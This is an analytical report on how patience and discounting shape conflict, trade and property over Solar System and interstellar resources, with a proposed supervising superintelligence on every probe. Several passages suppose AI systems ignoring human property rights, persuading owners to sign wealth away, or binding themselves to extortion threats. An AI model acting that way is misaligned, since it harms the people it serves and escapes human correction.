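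When today's gains make an actor stronger tomorrow, patience can make conflict worse. Using a model of conflict over time, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996, *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*) find that actors waste more when they value the future more. Waste also rises with potential growth, the actors' initial resources and the effectiveness of conflict. A patient actor cares more about a small early advantage that will keep growing, so it may fight harder for it. AI-driven growth in the Solar System could well produce such advantages. However, the model doesn't let the actors settle their dispute, so it is better evidence about how patient actors fight than about whether they would reach a deal.

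The race for a particular star is close to a one-round game. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that invading a settled system is usually a net loss, "even for very patient invaders". If so, a rival that cheats and arrives first can keep the star, and a threat to take it back isn't credible.

Stopping a cheat's probe on the way is also difficult. A probe travelling to a star 100 light years away at 99% of light speed arrives a year after a light signal sent at the same time, so anyone who wants to get there first has less than a year to notice the launch and send something faster. If the probe travels at 99.9% of light speed, they have about five weeks. If it were going to Andromeda at 99%, they would have about 25,000 years, but they would still need a faster probe.

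Others could punish an actor that broke an agreement if it still had factories or people in the Solar System. The threat would work well against a firm that wanted to keep doing business there. It might not deter a patient AI system that cared only about the total number of stars it could use, since a galaxy could be worth far more to it than everything it would lose at home. Patience makes an agreement more valuable to such a system, but it also makes ordinary punishment a weaker deterrent.

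### An enforcing AI system on every probe

Forethought proposes putting a supervising AI system on every probe, so nobody would have to punish violations from a distance. The system would be superintelligent and would enforce a short list of rules on the spot. Forethought calls it a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does little else. *AI 2040*, a plan for the coming decades from the AI Futures Project, mentions the idea in passing in a supplement on space governance, and Forethought notes that others had suggested similar systems before.

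The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It could inspect large factories and computers, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It would enforce rules against racing, such as limits on the energy a colony could use to launch probes. The other rules would forbid creating suffering on an astronomical scale and doing anything that might destroy the universe, if physics allows that.

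The arrangement could also help patient rivals reach voluntary agreements. If two settlements signed a contract, their nightwatchmen could check that both kept it, so neither would have to wait millions of years to learn that the other had cheated. This would remove the main limit on cooperation in the repeated game, because the length of a round would no longer depend on the distance between them.

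Forethought says the nightwatchman must be in place before the launch of the first probe that could start a race and win it. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with the probe, or might arrive and be defeated by the colony the probe had founded. Slow probes and those that can't copy themselves could leave without one. Designing the nightwatchman carefully might delay the first launches, but a patient actor would lose very little by waiting if it trusted its rivals to wait too.

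Each nightwatchman would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all future time, to be well below one. With 10²² settled stars and independent failures, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be below one in 10²². Identical systems wouldn't fail independently, though, because a single bug could affect all of them. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty, and one rogue colony might be enough to start a new race.

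The rules could block moral and social progress indefinitely if they are too broad or too hard to change, but someone will find a way round them if they are too narrow or too easy to change. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the supplement itself accepts that torture and slavery are hard to define and that advanced AI might have to help define them. A rule against wasteful racing would also be hard to define, because the same fast probe could be part of a race or a sensible way to get to a distant galaxy before it moved out of reach.

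Extensive surveillance would also conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could shut down once settlers had reached every available star, ideally after the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. It says it would probably oppose the whole proposal without strong guarantees that the systems would enforce only the narrow rules, but nobody can give such guarantees today.

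A reader of Forethought's proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends expanding in smaller steps. Everyone's resources would first grow tenfold, and people would see what went wrong before allowing the next increase. Most of this could happen inside the Solar System, where others would notice a violation within hours and could still respond. The plan would work only if nobody launched a fast probe in the meantime.

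*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a related system, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would start on Earth. A leading power or a coalition would build it to keep the peace, and it would also block premature claims to space. The paper compares such claims to a treaty in 1700 that gave England the Milky Way in exchange for Canada. The other powers wouldn't have known how much they were giving away, and they had no right to decide for future generations. An impatient government today might accept a similar bargain.

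One reply to that proposal is that talks about space have no neutral fallback if they fail. On Earth, the fallback could be present property rights without war. Space has no existing owners, and every possible fallback favours somebody. An equal share for each person would favour populous states, while giving each actor whatever it could have won in a race would favour those with the best probes. Actors might therefore have to settle much of the dispute over distant stars before they could agree to build the system meant to give them time to settle it.

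## Conflict over near resources and trade with impatient actors

A star that takes a thousand years to reach is worth almost nothing to an actor with a 5% discount rate, so whatever this actor wants from space has to come from the Solar System. If two such actors want the same asteroids, neither will accept a distant star as compensation.

Threats of later punishment are less likely to deter impatient actors. Suppose an actor can seize an asteroid worth 5 units today, and others will eventually respond in a way that leaves it 20 units worse off. At a 5% annual discount rate, the threat deters the actor only if the response comes within about 28 years, whereas at 0.1% it would still work if the response took almost 1,400 years.

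Both reasons for expecting impatient actors to fight over nearby resources are weaker than they look. Inside the Solar System, rivals could notice a seizure of resources within hours and respond within a few years, which is soon enough to deter an actor that discounts at 5% a year. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people and discounts by 1% per subjective year might be an exception, because it would ignore punishment more than 51 days away.

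Fighting is also a kind of investment, because weapons use up resources before they capture any. If a fleet takes 10 units of resources to build now and captures 15 units' worth of asteroids in ten years, the asteroids are worth about 9 units today at a 5% discount rate and 13.6 at 1%. Only the more patient actor would build the fleet.

### Near resources as capital

The first probes will have to be built with materials and energy from the Solar System, so a patient actor wants near resources partly for what they make possible later. Let R be the value of using some asteroids within the Solar System, F the value of everything they could lead to later, and β the weight an actor gives to that later value. The asteroids are then worth R + βF to that actor.

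If R is 1 and F is 10, the asteroids are worth 1.5 to an actor with a β of 0.05 and 11 to an actor with a β of 1. A β of 0.05 is roughly the weight an actor with a 3% discount rate gives to a benefit a century away. In a Tullock contest, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth to them, so two impatient rivals would spend 0.375 each and two patient rivals would spend 2.75 each. The patient rivals would spend 5.5 in total, more than five times what the asteroids are worth for nearby use.

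The gap shrinks if the later benefits come sooner. If they were only ten years away, the asteroids would be worth 8.4 to the actor with a 3% rate. F might also be close to zero for a patient but satiable actor, which would then fight no harder than an impatient one.

These calculations also assume that what the rivals give up to fight, such as labour or present comfort, has no later use. But weapons made of metal and energy use up the same capital that the rivals are fighting over, so a patient actor also places a higher value on what it uses up in the fight.

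For example, suppose two rivals each have one unit of capital. Each turns part of it into weapons and puts the rest to work, and they divide the output in proportion to their weapons. Later, the working capital produces ten times as much, and they divide that in the same proportions. Each rival does best to turn half its capital into weapons, however patient it is. A patient actor gains more from an extra weapon, but it also loses more by having less capital at work.

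### How a longer view can worsen conflict

Patience increases arming in this example if an early lead grows. Suppose the rivals divide the later output in proportion to the squares of their shares of the first, so that a 60–40 division becomes 69–31. Each rival then turns 57% of its capital into weapons if β is 0.05, and 66% if β is 1. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) also find that rivals waste more when they value the future more, and their result relies on the same kind of link between present success and later strength.

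Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, extend the idea to open war. Rivals usually have a reason to settle, because war destroys things they could have shared. But a settlement leaves the opponent in place, whereas winning a war now can bring a permanent advantage. War can therefore break out even when both sides know exactly how much it will destroy, and it becomes more likely the more they value the future.

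For example, two equal rivals might share a group of asteroids that produces 10 units a year. In peacetime each gets 5 but spends 2 on weapons to deter the other, which leaves 3. A war would stop all production for 20 years, after which the winner would get all 10 units a year and need no weapons. Each side can therefore expect an average of 5 units a year after the war. An actor with a 1% discount rate values that as much as 4.1 units a year starting today, which is more than the 3 it gets in peacetime, so it prefers war. An actor with a 5% rate values it only as much as 1.8 units a year, so it keeps the peace.

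Both rivals would do better still if they disarmed and kept 5 units each, but neither can safely disarm unless someone enforces the agreement. The example also assumes that an even chance of 10 units is as good as a guaranteed 5. A satiable actor content with 3 units wouldn't take the gamble.

Patience can also delay a peaceful settlement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. A longer view makes promises easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms more important, since the parties will live with them for longer. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives way.

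Suppose two rivals could divide 100 units a year either 60–40 or 40–60, and neither gets anything until one accepts the smaller share. If they are equally stubborn, the average standoff lasts five years when both have a 5% discount rate and 250 years when both have a 0.1% rate. In either case, the rivals lose 20% of the total value, measured at their own discount rate. But anyone else who needed the disputed resources would have to wait much longer if the rivals were patient.

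But long standoffs aren't inevitable. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They did this even though they had no maps and Columbus insisted he had reached Asia. Two powers that want to exclude everyone else may settle quickly, although the people already living in the Americas had no say in the agreement.

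### Would an early lead last?

The argument that patient actors fight harder depends heavily on whether an early lead grows. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. Actors first compete for control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. They then compete for the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Finally, they compete for the galaxy.

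Stone guesses that the first stage is about 70% likely to settle who controls the future and the second about 30%, with almost nothing left for the third. An actor that wanted the galaxy would do better to capture the Sun's energy first than to send a craft straight to Alpha Centauri. It could then launch many faster probes and interfere with its rivals' launches. It might also block the laser that a rival's craft needed to brake at its destination. If this is right, the most patient and resource-hungry actors have the strongest reason to fight over the Solar System.

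A small head start in building the swarm could matter a great deal, because each collector supplies energy for making more. In an earlier plan for such a swarm, the builders mine 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. Stone estimates that after four years of this growth the leader would have about 80 times its original collecting area. If the leader had started with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's.

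Stone expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years. One reader asks why it couldn't be much faster, since machines that doubled in number every month might dismantle Mercury in about four years. The same reader doubts that a large gap would open, because if self-replicating industry were possible in space, it would also be possible on Earth, and every group with the technology would start growing at once. Another reader suspects that growth on Earth alone would give somebody a decisive advantage before the second stage began. Stone replies that a power that was weaker on Earth might still overtake the leader by moving into space first.

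Stone thinks there is about a 20% chance that somebody could hide the early stages, for example by posing as an asteroid-mining company or building on the far side of the Sun. But most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and one reader objects that developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

The value of a lead depends on how fast the machines multiply. If two actors grow at the same rate until together they use all the sunlight, a one-year lead gives the leader 53% of it when their collectors double every five years, 67% when they double every year, and more than 99.9% when they double every month. Very fast growth would therefore make the start of construction an especially dangerous time.

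Impatient actors would want the sunlight too. If the swarm took 30 years to build, it would keep 41% of its value for an actor with a 3% discount rate and 22% for one with a 5% rate.

The philosopher William MacAskill also worries, in *How to make the future better*, one of his 2025 "Better Futures" essays for Forethought, that whoever grabs unowned resources in the Solar System could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, quote his view that the rule in space will quite likely be "seizers keepers", but they doubt that the first owners would keep their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can make the best use of them. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes,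 and a democratic government can break up a firm that becomes too powerful.

Goldstein and Salib even defend letting the first arrivals keep what they take, provided the holdings are clearly defined and of moderate size. Common ownership would give people less reason to put resources to use, and very small holdings would let many owners obstruct a large project.

The comparison with oil and steel is only partly reassuring. Other companies could drill elsewhere, and the government that broke up Standard Oil was far more powerful than the company. The Sun contains 99.8% of the Solar System's mass, and an actor that controlled most of its light might be more powerful than any government. Trade could still improve the outcome, but the leader could set the terms.

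### A trade across 10,000 years

Differences in patience give actors a reason to trade as well as a reason to fight. For example, suppose two actors each have 5 units of near resources and a secure claim to 500 far units that nobody can use for 10,000 years. One has no time preference and values every unit at 1. The other discounts at 5% a year, so its 500 far units are worth less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ of a near unit to it. If it sells them all to the patient actor for one near unit, both gain.

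The trade also changes how tempting war is. Under the table's assumptions, a war would destroy one near unit on each side and give the winner everything else.

| Actor | Value without trade | Value with trade | Chance of victory that makes war attractive without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 505 | 1,004 | 50.1% | 99.6% |
| Impatient (5%) | 5 | 6 | 62.5% | 75% |

Without the trade, the patient actor is more dangerous. It cares about 1,010 units and the war would destroy only two of them, so it will fight if the odds favor it even slightly. The impatient actor cares only about the ten near units, so destroying a fifth of them is a serious loss. After the trade, the patient actor already has nearly everything it could win, so it has little to gain from war.

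The patient actor would gain even if it gave up all 5 of its near units. It would probably have to give up only a little, because the impatient actor would settle for almost nothing and loses more if the talks are delayed. Most ordinary discounters would make a similar sale.

| Seller's discounting | Value today of its 500 far units, in near units | Would it sell them all for one near unit? |
|---|---|---|
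| 5% a year | less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ | Yes |
| 0.1% a year | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.01% a year | 184 | No |
| Hyperbolic, with k at 3% a year | 1.7 | No, but it would for two |
| No time preference | 500 | No |

Only actors with different time preferences can avoid conflict by trading far units for near ones. Two equally patient actors would each want too much in return for their far units, and two impatient actors would each refuse to give up near units for far ones. Actors with the same time preference could still share the near units peacefully without such a trade.

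The trade also depends on secure claims to the far units. If a near unit can help build probes worth another 10 units later, the patient actor values it at 11 and still gains by trading it for 500 far units. But if the far units are unclaimed and one near unit is enough to build a probe that could take them all, the patient actor has no reason to trade. It would keep its near units and try to get more.

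In *Convergence and Compromise*, another of the "Better Futures" essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are hopeful about bargains between people with different values, because each side could give up what matters little to it in return for what matters a great deal. They see two main dangers. If a few actors held nearly all the power, the rest would have little to bargain with. Actors might also profit by threatening to destroy what others value.

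### Keeping the bargain

In the trade above, the patient actor hands over its side of the trade at once and waits 10,000 years for what it gets in return. By the year 9,990, the far units are only ten years away, and an actor that still discounts at 5% a year values each of them as much as 0.61 units available immediately. If the seller or its heirs are still powerful, they will want the far units back. This is consistent with exponential discounting, because the seller always valued those units highly in the year 9,990 but gave that year almost no weight when it signed.

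The buyer therefore has to consider how long the contract will last. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody cancels it, 500 far units are worth only 0.02 near units even to an actor with no time preference, so the actor won't give up one near unit for them. The yearly chance would have to be below about 0.06% for the trade to be worthwhile. Terms very favorable to the buyer could themselves make cancellation more likely, because a later government might declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyer's probes.

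Buyers could protect themselves by settling the far units early and defending them. If defenders had the advantage there, an old contract would matter much less once the buyers had moved in. Buyers who settled early would also not have to trust a court or an AI system for 10,000 years.

Contracts that require continuing work are harder to enforce than a plain sale of unused stars, which is much simpler because the seller only has to stay away. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will use some of his resources to create as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy will run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running happy minds might look like computers running copies of Earl. Even if Earl could tell the difference, the news would take millions of years to reach him.

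The impatient actor may gain more from extortion than from an honest sale. It could demand the patient actor's 5 near units and threaten to ruin its 500 far ones if it refuses. The patient actor would have 500 units if it paid, and only 5 if it refused and the threat was carried out. The impatient actor would get 5 units, compared with 1 from the sale, and it wouldn't care if the far units were lost.

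But sending a destructive probe uses up near resources and gains the impatient actor nothing once the patient one has refused. To make the threat credible, the impatient actor would have to bind itself to carry it out, perhaps by giving an AI system instructions that nobody could change. The patient actor could likewise bind itself never to give in. If both did so without knowing of the other's commitment, they could lose everything either hoped to gain from the far units. Rules against these threats would therefore need to be in force before anyone could make such commitments.

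### The dispute over owning galaxies

All these bargains assume that property rights will still hold after AI transforms the economy. In 2026, people disputed whether shares in today's AI companies might one day buy moons or even galaxies.

Sceptics point out that property rights depend on the power to enforce them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had stronger forces, and a superintelligent AI system might have a far greater advantage over human shareholders. Even if it respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Several such systems might respect one another's property because war would leave them worse off, without offering people the same protection. Even a system that cared about humanity might not preserve today's distribution of wealth.

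*Dos Capital* makes the related objection that if AI systems could own capital, the ones instructed to earn the highest returns would end up with all of it. It also questions whether private property would remain secure on the scale of galaxies, since it isn't reliably secure on Earth.

Many defenders of the idea don't think it is likely. One gives a more than 90% chance that a superintelligence would ignore human property rights, but still thinks the remaining possibility deserves attention. AI systems might keep following their developers' published rules, including a rule to obey the law. The officials and executives who set those rules would mostly be rich people with good reason to keep money valuable. An executive who wanted to change the rules in secret would need help from many employees, some of whom might refuse or alert the government.

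Alternatively, a small group might control the first superintelligence and disagree about what to do with the universe. It could divide space into slices, like a pizza, and have AI systems protect each member's slice. The division might follow shareholdings in the company, though the group might prefer to give its own members equal slices and outside investors nothing.

Property can also emerge without a state. In the hawk–dove game from evolutionary biology, two animals meet over a prize, and each can fight or give way. If the harm from an injury would exceed the value of the prize, an animal that fights for what it already holds but gives way to an earlier owner can do better than one that always fights. AI systems might adopt a similar convention for stars. But a patient actor may value near resources more than what it would lose from an injury. With the figures used earlier, asteroids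 are worth 1.5 units to an impatient actor and 11 to a patient one, so an injury that does 5 units of harm would deter only the impatient actor from fighting over them. If the injury also threatened the patient actor's distant plans, it would have much more to lose and might respect the convention.

The sceptics' case is strongest where human owners have nothing an AI system needs and cannot defend themselves. It is weaker for trade between AI systems of similar strength, which could honour each other's claims even if all human-owned shares were worthless. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI systems would need a place in the economic and political order, which would require new institutions. AI systems that could own property would at least have a reason to support the rules that protected it.

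Ownership could also have limits. A buyer might pay less for a galaxy if it agreed to inspections to confirm that nobody was suffering there. But the sellers would have to prevent the inspectors from abusing their position, and the inspectors would need to be safe from deception by the buyer.

### Tradable shares and permanent inequality

The epilogue and space governance supplement of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, consider a market in distant resources in which everyone would receive claims to space and could sell them for property on Earth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team took this material out of the main text because a discussion of how to auction galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

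The accessible universe contains about as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways. An equal share for each living person would be the equivalent of two and a half Milky Ways. By one rough estimate, if people valued all this matter as highly as all the property on Earth, each galaxy would cost about $25,000. The price could be much lower if most owners were impatient.

A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that many people would sell their part of the universe. Even those with little interest in it might keep it, and buyers might not have enough money to persuade more than a small minority. This could well be true of people who like the idea of having a galaxy named after them, since they would benefit at once. It seems less likely to be true of someone who wants only what the galaxy could produce in 10,000 years and discounts that at 5% a year.

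The same reader dislikes the thought of religious fundamentalists controlling large parts of the universe. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out fight over values, and that many religious wars ended when people agreed to tolerate each other. If groups divided up space and tolerated each other's values, they might avoid a similar conflict, even if they had no wish to trade.

The most serious objection to a free market in these claims is that it could make inequality permanent. A thousand galaxies can support about a thousand times as many years of conscious life as one, so people who happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived might live a thousand times longer than the poor. The poor would still live far longer and more comfortably than people do today.

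An impatient seller might not care at the time. At a 5% discount rate, the first 92 years account for 99% of the value of living forever. But the seller might later become more patient, or have children who are. Goldstein and Salib list a related market failure, in which people who don't expect to be alive in the far future invest too little in it. A sale could look fair to both parties and still deprive everyone who comes after the seller.

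Critics of the plan cite Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in its companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. To prevent a similar outcome in space, the critics suggest banning sales of space claims, loans against them, and very long leases. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and American law prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits.

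A complete ban would also rule out the trade described above, so the patient actor would again be willing to fight at odds only slightly better than even. A ban meant to protect the poor could make war more likely unless someone also enforced the peace.

Releasing the claims gradually might be a better compromise. The supplement suggests making people wait before they can sell and distributing 10% of the resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. A person who sold the first share too cheaply would still receive later ones. One critic would allocate only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and hold a new competition or vote for each later shell of the same depth. A patient buyer would lose little by waiting for later releases. However, people could claim extra shares by copying themselves, so the rules might have to treat all of a person's copies as one claimant.

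Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Delay could let people correct a bad first division. But it also gives a leading power more time to take the Solar System, after which the others might have nothing left to negotiate with.

The expected rules could affect behaviour long before anyone launched a probe. If people believe their wealth when advanced AI arrives will permanently determine their share of the universe, they have reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. The supplement describes a similar danger: if bargaining power will decide the division, people may spend the crucial years of AI development competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risks. The most patient and resource-hungry actors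 would have the strongest reason to compete.

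## Selection for patience through reproduction and investment

Few actors today seem patient enough to pay much for a star they couldn't reach for thousands of years. But patient actors could become more common, or at least more powerful, without anyone becoming more patient. They might leave more successors than impatient actors, or save more and eventually own most of the wealth.

### Why a mother might discount by half per generation

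In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tries to predict how patient people should be if natural selection has shaped their preferences. He assumes that selection has reached an equilibrium, where no mutation that changed people's patience could spread. People should then be indifferent between two choices that do equally well at passing on their genes.

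In his simplest case, a mother can give up resources now so that her daughter has more at the mother's present age. Suppose a gene inclines the mother to do this.

1. The sacrifice slightly lowers the mother's chance of survival, and the gift later raises the daughter's.
2. Rogers compares the two women at the same age, so each can expect the same number of future births. If they are also equally well off, an extra unit of resources helps each of them equally.
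3. The daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying the gene, because she gets half her genes from her father.
4. The gene therefore spreads only if the daughter receives more than twice what the mother gives up.

So one unit now is worth two units a generation later. If a generation lasts T years and the interest rate is i, this means e^(iT) = 2, or i = (ln 2)/T. Rogers uses a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and gets 2.4% a year. Since people borrow and lend until the interest rate matches their own rate of time preference, he predicts a long-term real interest rate of roughly 2%.

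Population growth raises the discount rate, because each birth is a smaller share of a larger population. The full formula is i = (ln 2)/T + ρ, where ρ is the growth rate. Rogers sets ρ close to zero, since the human population barely grew for most of our history.

The halving repeats in every generation, so a granddaughter counts for a quarter. At a discount rate of 2.4% a year, a benefit keeps 37% of its value after 42 years, the time it takes a probe travelling at 10% of light speed to reach the nearest star. After 1,000 years it keeps less than a billionth. On this account, we would have evolved to have some interest in the nearest stars and almost none in the rest of the galaxy.

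Rogers also works out a more realistic case in which the mother doesn't know which relative will benefit, if any. A 20-year-old woman should discount at about 5.9% a year over the next five years but at 0.7% between the ages of 35 and 40. For rewards more than 50 years ahead, people of every age should discount at about 2%. The rate depends on her age and not on how far off the reward is, so her preferences don't reverse even though the curve isn't exponential.

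### Problems with the 2% figure

Rogers considers his result close to real interest rates. But the economist Jason Collins points out in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* that experiments usually find discount rates above 10% a year.

The derivation has problems too. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment under the same title as Rogers's paper, accept his basic idea that selection shapes preferences through their effect on reproduction. They reject the 2% prediction for three reasons:

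- A 20-year-old mother can save for a newborn who will be 20 in 20 years, and a 30-year-old can save for one who will be 30 in 30 years. Rogers's rule gives 3.5% a year for the younger mother and 2.3% for the older one. A single interest rate can't match both, so most mothers would make no such gift at all.
- Rogers's measure of reproductive success treats all children as alike, but a child who inherits more is more likely to survive and reproduce.
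- A daughter may die before she receives the gift, and Rogers leaves this out.

It is unclear whether sexual reproduction makes people less patient, and in one model it may well make them more patient. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) starts from a simpler rule, that selection favours a discount rate equal to the yearly chance of death plus the rate of population growth. It then adds sex and gifts to children. Because each child carries only half of a parent's genes, parents keep more for themselves and survive longer, which gives them more reason to wait.

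The simpler rule also gives low rates, since hunter-gatherers' yearly risk of death runs from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age 60. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain how rare disasters could raise the discount rate. They estimate that a population without deaths would grow by 5.5% a year, based on the birth rate of the Ache, a people of Paraguay. Long-run growth was close to zero, so deaths must have offset all 5.5 points. Ordinary deaths might account for 2 points, and a disaster with a 1% yearly chance of killing 97% of the population would account for the other 3.5. Such a disaster adds less than 1 point to anyone's yearly risk of dying, but it lowers long-run growth by more than that because the population takes so long to recover. Selection could therefore have produced a discount rate of about 5%.

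### AI systems that copy themselves

The ln 2 in Rogers's formula comes from a child's one-half chance of carrying a parent's gene. More generally, if a successor has a chance q of carrying a trait, the formula becomes −(ln q)/T + ρ. For an exact copy, q is 1 and the first term is zero. The table leaves out population growth and deaths.

| Successor | Chance that it carries the trait | Years per generation | Discount rate per year |
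|---|---|---|---|
| Human child | 50% | 28.9 | 2.4% |
| New believer in an idea | 10% | 28.9 | 8% |
| Redesigned AI system | 90% | 1 | 10.5% |
| Redesigned AI system | 99.9% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Exact copy | 100% | any | 0% |

In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) expected the longer horizon of asexual reproduction to win in the end. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (a Bayesian revises beliefs by the rules of probability). In a follow-up the same day, he said the analysis is much the same for clones, immortals and parents who design their offspring. He also suggested that selection among ideas may favor more impatience than selection among genes. His example, shown in the table, is an idea that a future host has a 10% chance of holding.

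The table shows why ease of copying isn't enough for selection to favour patience. If a company replaces its AI system every year and each replacement has a 10% chance of losing the old system's goal, selection favours more impatience about that goal than Rogers predicts for people. Companies also decide how many copies to run mainly by what customers will pay for, so a patient system has no advantage over an impatient one that does the same work. The selection argument applies properly only to systems that control resources and choose their own successors.

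Even exact copies would discount the future while their numbers were growing. If they doubled every year, one copy now would be worth two next year, so growth alone would give a continuous discount rate of 69% a year. In this report's terms, that rate reflects lost investment returns rather than pure time preference, which selection would push towards zero. Such systems would put all their resources into growth. Hanson noted that his models predict growth "as fast as possible", more like runaway self-replicating machines than the wise, slow immortals of science fiction.

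When growth stopped, the discount rate should fall to the yearly chance of destruction. Robson and Robalino show that selection favours individuals who adjust their rate when conditions change, but add that this ability would need repeated exposure to different conditions to evolve; a single boom in the Solar System wouldn't provide that. Systems that had evolved a fixed rate of 69% during the boom might go on wasting resources long after it ended, until more patient ones outlasted them.

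Shared faults could also keep the discount rate up. If a million copies run the same software, one flaw could destroy most of them, just as a disaster could wipe out most of a human population. At the odds in Robson and Robalino's example, that risk would add 3.5 percentage points to the rate.

### How savings compound

Investment can favour patience even if nobody reproduces. Suppose an actor's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, so that each 1% increase is worth the same however rich it is. Its best plan is then to divide its wealth among the years in proportion to the weight it gives each one. At a discount rate δ, the weights e^(−δt) add to 1/δ, so the present year gets a share δ. An actor with a 3% rate therefore spends 3% of its wealth each year, and one with a 1% rate spends 1%.

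If both earn 5%, the impatient actor's wealth grows by 2% a year and the patient actor's by 4%. Whatever return they both earn, the ratio of the patient actor's wealth to the impatient actor's grows at the difference between their discount rates. A patient actor that starts with a share s of all wealth will match everyone else's combined wealth after ln((1 − s)/s) divided by that difference.

| Gap between discount rates | From 1% of wealth to half | From 1% to 99% | From a millionth to half |
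|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 92 years | 184 years | 276 years |
| 2 points | 230 years | 460 years | 690 years |
| 0.1 points | 4,600 years | 9,200 years | 14,000 years |
| 0.0001 points | 4.6 million years | 9.2 million years | 14 million years |

Compounding quickly separates people who discount at 3% from those who discount at 1%, but it separates very patient actors only very slowly. An actor with no time preference would need 4.6 million years to overtake rivals that discount at one in a million a year. A fast probe could reach Andromeda in little more than half that time. These figures assume logarithmic utility (η = 1), where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η were 2, the times in the table would double.

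### What the theorems require

Frank Ramsey conjectured that patient households would eventually own all the capital and impatient ones none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, derived this outcome for households with different constant discount rates. As patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. By then, everyone else finds saving unattractive and has run down what they owned. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that in a similar economy where nobody can borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

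The impatient households in such models can still live on their wages. If AI systems did nearly all the work, wages might not be enough, and the same process could leave those households with almost nothing.

Bouché and Pakhnin find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that when people without wealth keep joining an economy, less patient people in some cases hold on to part of the capital. This could matter if new copies of AI systems constantly appeared and had to earn whatever they came to own.

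Survival among investors depends on good judgement as well as patience. According to Hanson's 1997 summary, *Evolution and market behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) finds that selection among investors favours logarithmic utility, the least possible discounting and beliefs close to the truth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives if no one could gain without someone else losing. This condition holds in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome at every date.

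Suppose investors bet once a year on a fair coin, and one of them thinks heads comes up 60% of the time. With logarithmic utility, that investor's wealth grows about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the wealth of an investor who knows the true odds. This would cancel the advantage of a discount rate 2 points lower. A larger gap in patience could outweigh the mistake, and *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica, Weinschelbaum and colleagues, 2015) remarks that evolution in such models "favors the patient over the smart".

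Blume and Easley warn that their result may fail when markets are incomplete. Markets for cosmic resources are extremely incomplete, since nobody can yet buy insurance against, for example, losing a star 10,000 years from now. In another paper, Blume and Easley show that the survival conditions in their earlier work are necessary but not sufficient, so an investor who meets them may still disappear.

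### Hanson on the arrival of long views

If selection favours patience so strongly, it is odd that patient institutions don't already own most of the world's wealth. A fund that earned 5% a year and reinvested it all for the past 500 years would have turned $1,000 into $39 trillion, but no such fund exists. Most charities spend nearly everything they receive, and even old university endowments have grown slowly.

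In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson attributes short planning horizons to the difficulty of planning. Animals plan for parts of a chase, early farmers learned to plan for about a year, and modern organisations manage modest plans for a few years. Long-term planners also have poor incentives, because they can spend a whole comfortable career on a 50-year plan that fails later, while a failed five-year plan can ruin a career.

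Hanson still expects competition to produce organisations that care about the distant future and plan for it well. He calls the time when they become dominant "Long View Day". He suggests bringing it closer by using prediction markets to judge long-term plans, or by freeing some investment organisations from tight human control and letting those that grow their assets best take over. He admits some unease about powerful organisations whose preferences differ from ours.

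His forecast depends on competition lasting long enough. AI systems that planned reliably over centuries could remove the obstacle he describes, but they would remove it for anyone they served, including an impatient owner. They would help patient actors more only because those actors have more use for such long plans.

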